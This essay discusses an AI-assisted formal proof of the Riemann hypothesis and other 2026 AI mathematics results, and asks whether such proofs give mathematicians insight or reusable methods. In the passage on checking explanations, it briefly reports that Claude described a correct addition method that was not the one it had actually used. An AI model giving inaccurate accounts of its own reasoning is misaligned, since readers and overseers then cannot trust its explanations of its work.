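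The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line would break the ceiling. The proof needs only a ceiling, not a floor, because a wave that swings down also has to swing up. The combinations are chosen so that the wave from that zero can't cancel out. The Mellin transform, a standard tool, turns the zero into a pole, which is a spike of known strength, and the proof shows that a ceiling with a small enough ε rules out a pole of that strength.

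The third step is much older. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. If there are no nontrivial zeros to the right of the line, there are therefore none to the left.

According to the atlas, Lean has also checked the later steps separately, with the ceiling as an assumption. This makes them reusable in a strict sense. If someone finds a simpler proof of the ceiling, the rest of the argument will work unchanged.

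### What readers have recovered

On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The new proof has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17,374,215 in the original, so more than 99.5% of the original's length was unnecessary.

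The 17 million lines therefore mostly reflected how Claude had written the proof, and were poor evidence that it had no short description. But a short proof is not necessarily easy to understand. Sernau's team published a separate edition for readers that is about four times as long as the compact edition. Wolfram's readable rule arrays were also larger than the smallest ones.

Other mathematicians have tried to explain the argument in prose. Rubinstein's first guide, written with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, appeared the day after the release. The second version works through the simplest case in full. Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation from a prime sum sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. This sampling keeps all the information about zeros to the right of the line.

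| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | 17,374,215 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | A short paper | The key arithmetic bound |

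Both prose accounts explain how the hypothesis follows from a bound on a sum over primes, but leave out the proof of the bound, which contains the new ideas. Mathematicians want to know more. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

People may also learn the wrong argument. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two don't correspond. A successful check of the Lean code may then be no evidence that the written argument is correct. Similarly, when Claude described how it added 36 and 59, it gave a correct method but not the one it had used. Anyone who asks an AI to explain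 the Riemann proof needs to compare the explanation with the Lean code, or at least check that the explanation is correct on its own.

### Results that people understood sooner

Several other AI results from 2026 were much easier for people to understand. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps for n numbers, and many results in computer science relied on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. Researchers had similarly assumed that the exponent 3 could not be lowered for finding the shortest routes between every pair of n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

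The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², even ignoring any overhead from the new method. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. That they could do so is about the best evidence of a reusable method that we can get from an output, because people can strengthen a proof only if they know which steps could give more than the original author got out of them.

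The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It implies that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), an article in The Quantum Insider, reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson adds in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The system may have done a very large search in that time, but it found an argument that people could follow.

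OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is different because the result is itself a procedure. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A faster method usually starts with a trick for small matrices and applies it to blocks of larger ones. To illustrate the exponent, suppose a trick multiplied 16-by-16 matrices with 512 multiplications of entries instead of the school method's 4,096. Repeating it on larger and larger blocks would take about n^(9/4) steps, because 16^(9/4) = 512. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Maier reports that OpenAI published a method with this exponent in October and proved in November that no method can have a lower one. Outside researchers have since found their own proof that the faster method works.

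A procedure can be reusable before anyone understands it, since a computer can run it on any pair of matrices. Understanding it would still help people adapt it, for instance to matrices that are mostly zeros. People have independently confirmed this method, but not the central estimate in the Riemann proof.

Counterexamples are a minority of AI's results on prominent open problems, so these successes may not be exceptions. A counterexample can be a single object that a search happened to hit, and checking it may teach us very little about any other problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results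 over the past decade.

AI proofs are good evidence against the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. They are weaker evidence that a system used a reusable method, because search can also produce proofs, and some counterexamples come from a construction that works on a whole family of problems. But a proof has to contain a reason that covers every case, so there is usually more to learn from it than from a counterexample.

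### Whether a proof has to give people insight

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a result nobody understands shouldn't count as a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it should give them insight. They accept that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. But they think such proofs are special because a reader can in principle see why the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it.

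Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check, so nobody has to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. But the person who runs it learns only that the theorem is true, not why. Mathematicians were already in this position with over a thousand cases of the four-color proof, though they understood the plan that connected those cases.

However, insight works badly as a definition of proof. If the experts who studied the Aaronson–Ambainis proof needed a week to follow it, the same text would have changed from a non-proof into a proof during that week. Whether it counted as a proof would also depend on who read it. It seems better to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that mathematicians want more than a proof. The 3SUM and Aaronson–Ambainis results also count against any general claim that AI proofs provide no understanding. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is much stronger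 when applied to a single proof in its first weeks.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari replies that this attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Alpöge could hardly have thrown the proof away, and releasing it lets everyone start reading it.

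Calegari borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's analogy of a library that contains every possible book. In the analogy, Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. The analogy also leaves out how the book was found, which is the hardest part. The library is like the search space of a brute-force program, and almost every book in it is nonsense. Finding the proof took a reusable method, even if the proof itself contained none, whether that method belonged to Alpöge, to Claude's network or to the way they worked together.

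One of Calegari's readers compared Alpöge's argument to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians accept even though no single person fully understands its proof. But that proof is spread over many papers, whose authors each understood their own part. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of his argument, and there may have been steps that nobody understood on the day he published it.

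In an August 2026 paper, Tao argued that mathematicians should place more value on digestion, the work of turning a correct proof into ideas that people can use. When three AI-assisted results came out on 20 November, he ranked them by how digested they were. According to Torres, he put a readable proof about the Euler equations first, then a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations, and last the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

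The later results support him. Digestion led Alman and Vassilevska Williams to a stronger theorem, so it does more than help readers. But it needs a careful definition, because Sernau's rewrite removed nearly all of the proof's length and left the central estimate about as mysterious to most mathematicians as before. A reward for shorter proofs would mainly encourage compression, which Claude can evidently help with. A better test would be whether someone other than the author can use the ideas to prove something new.

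Aaronson expects people to find the ideas in the Riemann proof, though he thinks it will take years. Judging by progress so far, that may be too pessimistic for the proof's outline but reasonable for the rest. Within two weeks, readers could explain why an upper bound on a prime sum would settle the hypothesis. They can also say in one sentence that the main new idea is to substitute a long chain of theta lifts for multiplicity. Knowing when this idea works would be much more useful than that description, but readers can't yet explain why the chain gives a strong enough bound.

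### Three ways a method can be missing

When people can't learn a method from a proof, the proof may contain no method, it may contain one they haven't found yet, or it may contain one that only a machine can use. These possibilities lead to different expectations about what will happen next, but people often fail to distinguish them when they argue about understanding.

For some short theorems, even the shortest proof is enormously longer than the statement. Suppose a formula could take the length of any statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide by brute force whether any given statement has a proof, by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so there can be no such formula.

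The Riemann hypothesis doesn't seem to be one of the extreme cases. Its shortest proof can be no longer than Sernau's version, and 76,000 lines is well within what people have written and checked together. The link to Stepanov's method also makes it unlikely that the argument is just a series of unrelated steps. Part of the central estimate could still be a long calculation with no simple explanation, like the list of arrangements in the four-color proof. It would be hard to prove that no shorter account existed, as it is for the weights of a network.

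The most likely explanation is that people haven't extracted the method yet. At the start of December the proof had been public for only about two weeks, it draws on many specialties, and readers have made steady progress, starting with the easier parts. If this explanation is right, someone should soon be able to write a proof of the ceiling that specialists can read, and then adapt it to a case that Alpöge and Claude didn't cover. If several years of expert work produced only shorter Lean files, the case for a method that people could use would be much weaker.

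A method that only a machine can use would be the strangest outcome, but it is plausible. AlphaZero's network could judge new positions years before researchers began to read any of its reasoning. Claude has helped shorten the Riemann proof to a fraction of its length, which suggests that it can work with the argument more easily than people can. This evidence isn't decisive, because much of the shortening could have come from removing repetition, and Sernau and his colleagues guided the work.

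A better test would be to extend the argument to Dedekind zeta functions, which Alpöge expects to be possible with more time. If a fresh session of Claude proved the extension quickly with the Lean files, and another session failed without them, the files would contain a method that Claude could reuse, even if no person could explain it. If both sessions succeeded equally fast, the method would more likely be in the network, and the files would be only one product of it. If neither could do it without another six weeks of Alpöge's guidance, much of the reusable method may have been his.
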